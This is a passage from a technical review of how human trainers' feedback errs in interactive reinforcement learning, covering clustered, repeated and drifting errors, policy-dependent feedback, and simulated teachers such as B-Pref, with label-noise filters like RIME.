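The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of clustering than for others. Studies of interactive learning show directly that people's labels depart from the oracle's more in some situations than in others, and large datasets of image labels support this. There is much less evidence that a trainer repeats the same mistake, and it comes from people rating language models' answers. The evidence for runs of mistakes comes mainly from experiments with rodents. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) listed as an open question in which contexts a system can rely on people's feedback, and the question remains largely open for trainers of interactive agents.

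*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. People watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. The smaller the difference between the two clips' true rewards, the less often people chose the clip with the higher reward. This contradicts the assumption that choices are flipped at a fixed rate, but the standard preference model predicts it. Under that model, the better clip has an 88% chance of being chosen when the rewards differ by 2, and 62% when they differ by 0.5.

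Some agents make the problem worse because their method of choosing questions favors close pairs. They train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Mu and colleagues prove that this tends to select pairs with similar rewards, assuming that the models' estimates are equally uncertain for every clip. The predicted preference changes fastest near a tie, so small differences between the models' reward estimates produce large differences in their predicted preferences. At a tie, the predicted preference changes about 2.4 times as fast as when the rewards differ by 2. A researcher who measures a trainer's accuracy on random pairs will therefore overestimate the trainer's accuracy on the pairs these agents choose.

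*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes consistent ways in which people's feedback departed from the oracle's. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart.

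In all three games, agents did clearly worse with human labels than with labels from the score. Random mistakes do not seem to explain this gap in Pong and Breakout. The researchers randomly flipped 5% to 10% of the labels from the score, the range of mistake rates they had seen in people, and this made little difference in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, random flips at these rates also did considerable harm. The comparison is only suggestive, because the human labels came from very few training runs.

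Different people can also depart from the oracle in the same way. In some of Cao and colleagues' comparisons, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A majority vote would preserve this kind of departure.

The map of people's accuracy in Mountain Car by Bignold and colleagues looks like better evidence than it is. It divides the task into 400 states, and the ten judges gave at most about 60 labels between them. Most states can have had no more than one label, which makes their measured accuracy either 0% or 100%. The map would look erratic even if every label had the same chance of being wrong. (Errors in the suggested actions did cluster, but delay may explain that.)

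Misunderstood situations are most harmful when trainers are wrong in them more often than right. Suppose a trainer is right 85% of the time in nine-tenths of the states and 35% of the time in the rest. Overall accuracy is 80%, but in the misunderstood states a majority vote of eleven labels is wrong 85% of the time. If labels were instead flipped at a fixed rate of 20% in every state, the vote would be wrong about 1% of the time.

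### Evidence from image labels

Researchers have measured annotators' errors more thoroughly in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to sort the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, into ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. The table compares the results with what we would expect if errors were independent and every wrong class were equally likely.

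| Share of images | Independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label wrong | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| Majority label wrong (random choice if all three differ) | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| All three workers chose the same wrong class | 0.007% | 0.48% |

The errors fell on fewer images than they would have if they had been independent, and voting removed fewer of them. The workers all gave the same wrong answer on about 240 images, compared with the three or four expected from independent errors.

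Some of this clustering arises because people confuse certain classes, such as trucks and cars. To test whether errors also depend on the individual image, Wei, Zhu and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar-looking images. They then compared people's errors in each group with synthetic errors that had the same rates of confusion between classes. The pattern of human errors changed from group to group, while the synthetic pattern stayed nearly the same. Their p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ overstates the evidence because they treated ten repetitions with altered versions of the same images as independent. The effect is still plausible and fits the shared errors in the table.

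A standard neural network was also between 4 and 9 percentage points less accurate when it learned from the human labels than from the synthetic ones. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gap was only 1.2 points, and one method designed for noisy labels did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones on the ten-class images. Clustered errors are therefore not always harder to learn from. Some of the apparent errors in the 100-class dataset were also correct descriptions, such as "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which had the official label "flatfish".

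Researchers have to measure the clustering of errors separately from the error rate. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) simulated label errors of varying severity and found that a higher error rate did not necessarily mean that errors depended more on the individual image.

These datasets support the claim that different people make mistakes on the same items. They cannot show that one person repeats a mistake, because no worker in the ten-class dataset labelled the same image twice. Labelling still images also differs from judging an agent that moves while the trainer is thinking.

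### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how often people repeat their choices. People compared pairs of answers from language models. Three days later, ten of them compared the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

Independent errors with C = 0.8 would produce this level of agreement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But fixed opinions on 36% of the pairs and coin tosses on the rest would also produce 68%. A researcher cannot distinguish these explanations from agreement alone. They would also need to know how often the first answers were correct, but these people were judging which answer they themselves preferred.

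People repeated their choice in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 59% where they had called it "slightly better". This fits the idea that close comparisons produce more errors, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports many cases in which people contradicted themselves. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In another dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Ratings of moves in Pac-Man may vary less, because the trainer can judge each move against a definite goal.

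The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistency was not neutral noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that a repeat test will not catch a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

### Lapses of attention

Attention rises and falls over time, so a trainer's mistakes may come in runs. *Patterns of neural activity in prelimbic cortex neurons correlate with attentional behavior* cites earlier work on such fluctuations in people. In its own experiment, rodents alternated between periods when they responded and periods of varying length when they did not. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switched between several levels of performance as they classified sounds or images. The experimenters aimed to produce states ranging from drowsiness to high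 arousal, so the mice may have switched more than they would in an ordinary task.

A person who watches an agent for half an hour probably has similar lapses, but these experiments cannot show how often they happen or how long they last. Sahni and colleagues saw volunteers look away from the screen, which suggests lapses but does not measure them. A lapse may also produce silence instead of mistakes, as it did in the rodents that stopped responding. Advise ignores silence, so such a lapse would slow the agent down without misleading it. Lapses are more dangerous when the trainer has to answer every question.

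### Testing recorded labels

Before testing for clusters, a researcher should correct the labels for delay and check the oracle. A trainer who consistently applies a different standard from the oracle's will appear to repeat the same mistake.

**Asking about the same items again shows whether a trainer's errors repeat.** The researcher should hide the repetition, for example by mirroring the video, as Cederborg and colleagues did, and should keep the instructions the same. The researcher can then measure how often a trainer who was wrong the first time is wrong again. For a trainer with 80% accuracy, this rate would be 20% if errors were independent and 60% if the trainer held fixed opinions on half of the items. Forty first-time errors are enough to distinguish these two cases. The repeated items should include some that the trainer got right, so that a repeated question does not hint at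 a mistake.

The share of items on which the trainer holds a fixed opinion can then be estimated from the overall agreement A:

f = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ = C² + (1 − C)².

With C = 0.8 and 84% agreement, f is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. Items that are hard for everyone also raise f, so the researcher should show the same items to other people. If they make the same mistakes about as often as the first trainer repeats them, the items are probably hard or widely misunderstood. If they rarely make those mistakes, the trainer probably has a personal misconception.

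Repeated mistakes also make the measured accuracy less certain. If f is 0.5, five labels on each of 20 items give about as much information about a trainer's accuracy as 33 independent labels, since 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33.

To find where errors cluster, the researcher can compare error rates across groups of states. The groups should be chosen before looking at the errors, for instance by distance to the ghost or by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Small groups can differ a lot by chance. If a trainer is wrong 20% of the time everywhere and the researcher divides 200 labels equally into ten groups, the error rates of the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 27 percentage points. To check whether the observed differences are larger than chance would produce, the researcher can shuffle the errors among each trainer's labels a thousand times and record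 how much the groups differ each time. If the researcher chose the groups after looking at the errors, they have to confirm the pattern on a second set of labels.

One way to measure whether errors cluster is to check whether one error predicts the next. Suppose a trainer is right 90% of the time when attentive but guesses during lapses, which last for many labels and take up a quarter of the session. Overall accuracy is 80%, but the next label is wrong about 35% of the time after an error and about 16% of the time after a correct label.

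Hard stretches of play can produce nearly the same result without any lapses. Suppose the trainer is wrong 5% of the time in easy stretches and 35% of the time in equally long hard ones. The next label is then wrong 31% of the time after an error and 17% of the time after a correct label. To tell lapses from difficulty, the researcher has to compare labels of similar difficulty. Among those labels, an error still makes the next label more likely to be wrong in the first example, but not in this one.

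A regression can make this comparison for all the labels at once:

log-odds of an error = the trainer's baseline + b × difficulty + c × (1 if the previous label was wrong, otherwise 0).

A value of c clearly above zero suggests that errors come in runs. Each trainer needs a separate baseline, because otherwise a mixture of good and bad trainers would also make c positive. If the clips are recorded, the researcher can also show them to each person in a different random order, so that hard clips are no longer grouped together.

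A hidden Markov model can estimate how long lapses last by treating the trainer as switching between states of mind that the researcher cannot observe. *Behavioral Timing of Interictal Spikes* uses a simple version for animals. Each hidden state has its own probability of a correct choice, and the current state affects which state comes next. If the chance of leaving a lapse is 10% per label, the average lapse lasts ten labels.

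In this simple version, a hard stretch of play can look like a lapse. *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals* avoids this by including the stimulus in the model. In one state, the mice's choices depended strongly on what they perceived, and in the other, hardly at all. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes models of this kind that can also include recent choices and rewards. For a trainer, the stimulus would be how much better or worse the judged action is than the alternatives. The researcher should keep the second state only if it improves predictions on labels that were not used to fit the model. This test requires long recordings from each person.

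## Measuring change over a session

Lapses of attention are temporary, but a trainer can also change steadily over a session. Trainers who tire or lose interest make more mistakes or give less feedback, while those still learning the task make fewer mistakes as they go. Many trainers also adjust to how the agent responds, and stop praising what it has mastered. Either adjustment can look like a loss of accuracy in the log, even when accuracy hasn't fallen.

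### What a single C does to a changing trainer

Suppose a trainer is right 90% of the time in the first half of a session and 60% in the second, with the same number of labels in each half. Overall accuracy is 75%, and Advise with C = 0.75 gives every label a weight of 1.10. The correct weights are 2.20 for the first half and 0.41 for the second, so an early label should count more than five times as much as a late one.

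If an action gets one "right" in the first half and two "wrong" in the second, Advise computes a 25% probability that the action is good. With the correct weights, the log-odds are 2.20 − 2 × 0.41 = 1.39, a probability of 80%.

If the trainer instead improves from 60% to 90% accuracy during the session, overall accuracy is still 75%, and Advise still gives the action a 25% chance of being good. The correct probability is about 2%, because the two late labels are now the reliable ones. An improving trainer also gives the worst advice at the start, when the agent relies on it most, and Advise gives those early labels nearly three times the weight they should have.

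Estimating C during the session solves only part of the problem. Yamagata and colleagues included a decay factor in their method so that the estimate can adjust if a trainer's accuracy changes. They set it to 0.98, which makes older estimates count 2% less at each update, but they tested it only on simulated trainers whose accuracy stayed constant. The method also applies the current estimate to all of a trainer's labels. When the estimate for the declining trainer drops to 0.6, the reliable early labels lose most of their weight too. To avoid this, the agent would have to record when each label arrived and estimate C separately for each period.

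### Trainers who stop giving feedback

The best-known case of fading feedback is in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000). Users of LambdaMOO, an online text world, trained a chat program called Cobot by typing commands to reward or punish it. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. In five months, 254 people gave feedback on 3,171 occasions, about once for every 20 actions. One person, "User M", accounted for 594 of these occasions.

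Cobot learned a separate policy for each user. User M kept rewarding a word game called a roll call, and the policy for User M eventually chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Even so, User M and another dedicated trainer gave less feedback over the months. Cobot's average reward fell, which in most reinforcement learning experiments would mean the agent was getting worse.

Isbell and colleagues think that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, or to punish an occasional mistake. They also think that people's tastes changed as they got bored. Their study cannot separate these explanations, since a user may be both satisfied with a program and bored by it. It also ran for months, so it provides little evidence of how quickly feedback fades within an hour.

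Less feedback lowers L but need not change C, so it only slows Advise down. An agent that learns from silence may fare worse. Suppose a trainer is at first silent after 10% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, so silence is nine times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. Once the agent has mastered the task, the trainer is silent after 90% of both, so silence no longer indicates whether an action was good or bad. An agent that still uses the old ratio will treat silence after good actions as evidence that they were bad, and will start to unlearn the task.

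### The same action, judged differently

Trainers may praise less as a session goes on because they are tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report a short experiment whose results are hard to attribute to fatigue. They asked paid online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward), with "do nothing" at zero.

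The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the third and last episode, everyone saw it avoid the green cells but take a detour. The groups differed only in what they had seen the dog do in the first two episodes. These are their ratings of the first step in the last episode:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
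| Took the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been worse before tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. The first group differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01). Some of the effect may come from the instructions, which told people beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good".

An oracle that accepts only the shortest safe route would count the first group's praise as a mistake. A trainer who praised the detour early and criticised it later would therefore seem to become more accurate, despite having learned nothing.

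MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, and model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of these values over all the actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses each one. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's average in that state.

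Suppose an agent can stand still, take a detour or take a shortcut, worth 0, 5 and 10 points respectively. Its policy elsewhere stays the same, so these values do not change as it learns.

| Agent | Chance of standing still / detour / shortcut | V | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Intermediate | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 5.00 | 0 | +5.00 |
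| Skilled | 0 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 9.50 | −4.50 | +0.50 |

A trainer who follows the advantage function praises the detour at first and criticises it later, much as someone teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for coming near. Praise for the shortcut fades as the agent takes it more often. MacGlashan and colleagues derive both patterns from the formula, so a trainer's feedback can change in these ways while the trainer applies the same standard throughout.

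The dog experiment supports policy dependence better than it supports this formula. The advantage of the detour should be about zero for a dog that always takes it, and negative for a dog that used to do better. Instead, the unchanging dog got the lowest ratings, though not significantly lower than the dog that used to do better. People may have been punishing the unchanging dog for ignoring their earlier criticism.

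History may also matter less in other settings. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot's attempts at a card game from 1 to 10. A model that used only two features of the current attempt explained 84% of the variation in the average person's scores. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because the gap between successes (9.87 on average) and failures (4.20) alone accounts for more than half of the variation. The participants also knew the robot would not learn during the session, so they had less reason to adjust their scores to its progress.

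### Why COACH uses the advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for policy-dependent feedback. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. On average, that estimate equals the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. After feedback f on action a, it changes the parameters of its policy π by

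α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining an edge merely because they get more updates. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve.

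COACH doesn't update the agent when the trainer gives no feedback, so a trainer can stop praising a mastered action without making the agent unlearn it. TAMER, the framework that learns to predict a trainer's feedback, lacks this protection. If it predicts 4 points for standing still and receives 1, it lowers its prediction, and another action may then look better. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a robot. They rewarded it many times for staying still and later only once, after which it drove forward.

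They also compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a small simulated grid, with 99 runs for each combination of algorithm and feedback. COACH did best when the feedback followed the advantage function, and TAMER never reached the goal within the time limit in 29% of its runs with that feedback. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when feedback depended only on the action. Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so we can't tell from this comparison which one suits people.

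COACH also needs trainers to have a fair idea of the agent's current policy, which they can only infer from its behaviour. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) point out in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that a teacher may notice learning only once the change in behaviour is large enough to see. Until then, the teacher is comparing each of the agent's actions with an outdated idea of its policy.

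### What studies of trainers have tracked

Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which people trained robots and researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robots. Eight studies reported how much feedback the trainers gave, but only two reported how correct it was. There is therefore much more evidence that trainers change their behaviour than that their accuracy rises or falls.

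The evidence is strongest for people adjusting to the agent. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place 64 shapes and correct it when necessary. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for some people and 75% for others. People withheld necessary corrections from the 25% robot (p < 0.0001) and made unnecessary ones to the 75% robot (p = 0.017), the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected.

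Fatigue may have contributed, because the bad robot needed 48 corrections by hand and the good one only 16. Each person also saw just one level of skill. But if a trainer reacts the same way to an agent that improves, they will miss fewer mistakes and raise more false alarms as the session goes on. Overall accuracy could stay the same while both error rates change.

In three of the 20 robot-teaching studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, people exaggerated their actions or changed their timing in response to robots that only seemed to adapt, because their behaviour was scripted. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) found that people spent more time teaching robots that made errors. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) concluded from two datasets of people's reactions to robots that models of such reactions should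 account for the history of the interaction.

Trainers may tire in long sessions, but researchers should measure fatigue before building it into a model. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with a robot over repeated trials rated their fatigue, frustration and boredom at 1.69 out of 5. A trainer who has to judge every step may tire sooner than these collaborators did.

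Asking people whether they have improved is also unreliable. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), people controlled a robot that exaggerated its movements to help them understand it. They did better than people without this help, but did not feel that they had improved more (p = 0.69), perhaps because they spent only a minute with each version. Improvement may not last. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), people were guided to give better demonstrations, but retained little of the improvement once the guidance stopped. A researcher who coaches trainers beforehand should therefore check their accuracy later in the session too.

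### When the agent grades its own trainer

Without an oracle, an agent can estimate a trainer's accuracy by comparing the labels with its own policy, as in Yamagata and colleagues' method. But the policy changes as well, and its mistakes distort the measured agreement just as a flawed oracle's do. If the agent's errors are independent of the trainer's, the two agree this often:

| Trainer | Agreement when the agent is right 60% of the time | Agreement when the agent is right 95% of the time |
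|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time throughout | 56% | 77% |
| Falls from 90% to 60% | 58% | 59% |

The first trainer seems to improve by 21 percentage points, but only the agent has learned. The second trainer gets much worse, but the agent's progress hides almost all of the decline.

Yamagata and colleagues reduce this problem by using the policy's probabilities instead of a simple yes or no, and by giving estimates less weight while the agent's Q values are still close to zero. These changes help when the agent is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong.

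After the session, the researcher can rescore the whole log with a single policy, such as the agent's final one. That policy may still be wrong in places, but every label is scored against the same standard.

### Repeating fixed probe items

Even if the standard for scoring feedback stays fixed, the actions the trainer judges change over the session. As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot. A lenient trainer, who errs mostly on bad actions, would appear to improve without changing, because there are fewer bad actions to judge.

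Researchers can avoid this by inserting probes, which are short recordings with a known correct answer, at intervals throughout the session. Half of the probes should show good actions and half bad ones, so that each error rate can be tracked separately. Showing the same clip in every block gives the cleanest comparison, but trainers may remember their answers. It is safer to repeat only some clips, perhaps as mirror images, and to draw the rest from sets of equal difficulty. Each set should appear early for some trainers and late for others. Georgiou and colleagues used a similar design, with the same robot actions for everyone and seven of the eight games in random order.

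The researcher then compares accuracy by block. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) did this for people performing a cognitive task, splitting 100 trials into five blocks of 20, and found no significant change in accuracy. Blocks of this size can easily miss a change in one person, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 20 trials has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Twenty probes in each half of the session will usually reveal a fall from 90% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 probes in each half, so the researcher will normally have to combine data from several trainers.

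The researcher should tell trainers that the probes show a different agent, and whether to judge each action against the best possible action. Otherwise, trainers may judge the probes against the agent they have been training. The researcher can measure this effect separately by showing the same probe after a stretch of good play and after a stretch of bad play, as in the dog experiment.

Each cause of change should leave a different pattern:

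| Cause | Accuracy on probes | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or boredom | Falls, or answers become slower | Recovers after a break or a change of task |
| Learning the task | Rises | Mostly remains after a break |
| Adjusting to the agent | Stays the same | Ratings of a probe depend on the play before it |
| No longer praising mastered actions | Stays the same | Feedback returns when the agent makes an obvious mistake |

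In the last check, the agent deliberately makes a few mistakes after a long run of good play. A satisfied trainer who is still watching should object, while one who has lost interest may not. Several causes can act at once, so a trainer who learns while getting tired may show no change in accuracy. A break halfway through can help reveal this, because accuracy should then jump above its earlier level.

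If accuracy really changes, the researcher can estimate C for each block and weight each label using the estimate for its block. These estimates are rough when there are few probes. A trainer who gets 18 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the weight of a label could be anything from 0.8 to 4.4. Fitting one smooth curve to all the blocks gives steadier weights than estimating each block separately.

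## Building a simulated trainer with human-like errors

Once researchers have measured how people err, a simulated trainer can repeat those errors in as many runs as an experiment needs. The simplest simulated trainers copy a couple of averages from a human trial. More detailed ones add faults such as delay, or make mistakes more likely in some situations. Each addition needs its own data, which few existing simulated trainers have.

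### Plugging in measured averages

In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) tested an early version of the advice-storing agent that Liang and Cruz studied in 2026, using three simulated advisors. The values for the "realistic" advisor came from earlier work, including Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car trial, and each value was halved for the "pessimistic" advisor.

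| Advisor | Steps with advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 23.658% | 47.435% |
| Realistic | 47.316% | 94.87% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% |

In Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the realistic advisor sped up learning. Agents that stored its advice converged about 100 episodes earlier than agents that used each suggestion once. With the pessimistic advisor, both kinds did worse than an agent with no trainer, and many runs never converged.

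Taking the numbers from people is better than inventing them, but these are less reliable than they look. The students in the Mountain Car trial gave fewer than 200 suggestions in total. If the accuracy figure comes from those suggestions, it is based on fewer than ten mistakes.

An accuracy figure also applies only to the task and type of feedback for which it was measured. In the same trial, judgements were only about half as accurate as suggestions, so 94.87% would be far too high for a trainer who says "right" and "wrong". Nguyen and colleagues also used the realistic advisor for a simulated household robot steering around obstacles, although nobody had measured people's advice on that task. The number of actions matters too, because 47% accuracy is slightly worse than guessing in Cart Pole, which has two actions, but would be clearly better than guessing for the household robot, which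 has three.

An average also hides the differences between people. Suppose half of the trainers are right 95% of the time and the other half 65%, for an average of 80%. If a simulated trainer is right 80% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote over five of its labels is wrong 6% of the time. For the real trainers, the vote is wrong 0.1% of the time with the good ones and 24% with the poor ones, or 12% on average. The simulation therefore produces half as many wrong majorities as the real group, and it never produces the runs in which a poor trainer ruins the agent.

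The last problem occurs when a researcher simulates a fault that has already lowered the measured accuracy, so the fault counts twice. Suppose a trainer judges 95% of actions correctly but gives 60% of the labels one step late, and late labels are right half the time. The trainer's measured accuracy is then 68%. If the researcher enters 68% and also simulates the delay, the simulated trainer's accuracy drops to 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 57%.

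### Adding delay, silence and an early exit

The 2018 paper *DQN-TAMER* built a simulated observer for two small games, a maze and a taxi game in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The observer praised every move that brought the agent closer to its target and criticised every other move. It had three faults:

- Its labels arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1.
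- It stayed silent on some steps at random.
- In some experiments, it left for good after 30 episodes.

Delay cancelled the benefit of adding feedback to the reward, and rarer feedback slowed every method. When the observer left, an agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving, but the paper's own method, which also learns from the game's reward and relies less on feedback over time, continued to improve. A test with a single error rate would have missed the effects of rarer feedback and of the observer leaving, since neither makes a label wrong.

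The test was easier than it seems because the agents had the correct maximum delay of two steps, although they wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. A person whose labels arrive four steps late would have exceeded that maximum.

The observer's rule is also wrong in some situations because it measures distance as if the maze had no walls. When the agent has to step away from the goal to get around a wall, the observer criticises the correct move, and does so on every visit. A designer who writes a simple rule for the oracle can therefore unintentionally create a trainer that repeats the same mistakes in particular situations.

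Only one error rate in the paper was measured. In a demonstration with a small robot car, software used a camera to classify a person's facial expressions as praise or criticism, and it confused the two about 15% of the time. The car still learned its maze. However, the 15% covers only the software's errors, and the person's own misjudgements would add to them.

### The teachers in B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, did the same for preference labels. Their benchmark has one perfect teacher and five imperfect ones, all of which run on the same short program. For each clip, the program first adds up the true rewards, with a weight for each step:

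S = the sum of γ^(H − t) × r(t) over the steps t = 1, …, H,

where H is the length of the clip and r(t) is the reward at step t. It then prefers clip 1 with probability

**P(clip 1) = e^(β × S1) / (e^(β × S1) + e^(β × S2)).**

The constant β sets how closely the teacher follows the rewards. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the clip with the higher total reward. In between, it makes most of its mistakes when the totals are close. With β = 1, it chooses the worse clip 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5.

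The effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, a gap of 1 becomes 10, and the same teacher errs on that pair about once in 22,000 comparisons. A value of β from one task therefore does not carry over to another unless their rewards have the same scale.

The factor γ controls how much the teacher discounts earlier steps. At γ = 1, all steps count equally, but at γ = 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight. Such a teacher prefers a robot that stumbles early and recovers to one that walks well and stumbles at the end. If β is very large, the teacher gives the same answer whenever it sees the same pair of clips, so it repeats its mistakes.

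Three more settings work outside the formula. The program gives no answer if both clips have totals below a skip threshold, and labels the clips equal if their totals differ by less than an equality threshold. Otherwise it chooses a clip by the formula, then reverses the choice with probability ε, as in the fixed-rate flip. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error rate for a gap of 1 rises from 27% to 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 32%.

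| Teacher | Changed setting | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0) | None |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Wrong answers on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | One answer in ten reversed at random |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | No answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | No preference between similar totals |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Too much weight on the end of the clip |

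(The paper's appendix gives the Mistake teacher an ε of 0, which would make it identical to the oracle. The main text gives 0.1.)

Both thresholds move with the agent's skill:

threshold = 0.1 × (H / T) × the agent's average return per episode,

where T is the length of an episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the agent earns 600 points in it, an average 50-step clip is worth 30 points and the threshold is 3. When the agent earned only 100 points, the threshold was 0.5. The Skip teacher therefore raises its standards as the agent improves, a simple form of policy-dependent feedback.

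Lee and colleagues tested two preference-learning agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both agents did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers at random. In the hardest walking task, Skip and Equal worked better than Oracle, which has to choose a winner however small the difference. Assuming that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, barely helped with the Mistake teacher.

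These teachers can show which faults a method tolerates, but not how well it would work with people, because the values of β, γ and ε did not come from a human trial. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one fault, which makes the results easy to interpret but leaves out interactions between faults. They acknowledge that no single teacher may match real behaviour, and suggest combining them. A perfect teacher remains a common choice, and Cao and colleagues used one in their main experiments.

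*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* produces errors on close pairs in another way. It adds random noise to the rewards, and the simulated trainer answers according to the noisy values. If the noise in each clip's total has a standard deviation of 2, the trainer misranks 36% of pairs with a gap of 1 but only 0.2% of pairs with a gap of 8. The same method works for ratings, corrections and other types of feedback, so a researcher can compare them at similar noise levels. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's final performance, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. The paper also recommends fitting the noise to measurements of people.

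### A filter designed for random flips

The Mistake teacher lowered agents' performance so much in B-Pref that later researchers designed methods to counter it. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to PEBBLE, one of the agents that Lee and colleagues had tested. The filter compares each label with the prediction of the agent's own reward model. If the model gave the chosen clip a probability of p, the label's loss is −ln p, which is large when p is small.

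RIME then sorts the labels by their loss. It trains on those below a lower threshold, which starts high and is adjusted during training. It reverses labels with a loss above 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9, which means the model gave the chosen clip a probability below one in a thousand, and leaves out the labels in between. An untrained reward model's losses would be a poor guide to which labels are wrong, so RIME also trains the model before the first labels arrive, using a reward for visiting unfamiliar states.

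With 30% of the labels flipped at random, RIME's average return in a walking task was 741, compared with 431 for PEBBLE. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%. RIME still needed many labels, and its return in the walking task fell to 493 when it had half as many.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a small trial with five students who had no background in robotics. The students gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and contradicted a hand-written reward nearly 40% of the time. RIME learned much better than PEBBLE from these labels. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the 40% may include cases where the students had a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that resemble human ones more closely.

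### Errors that depend on the situation

In their January 2026 tests of RIME, Li and colleagues compared uniform flips with five types of designed error, each at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%:

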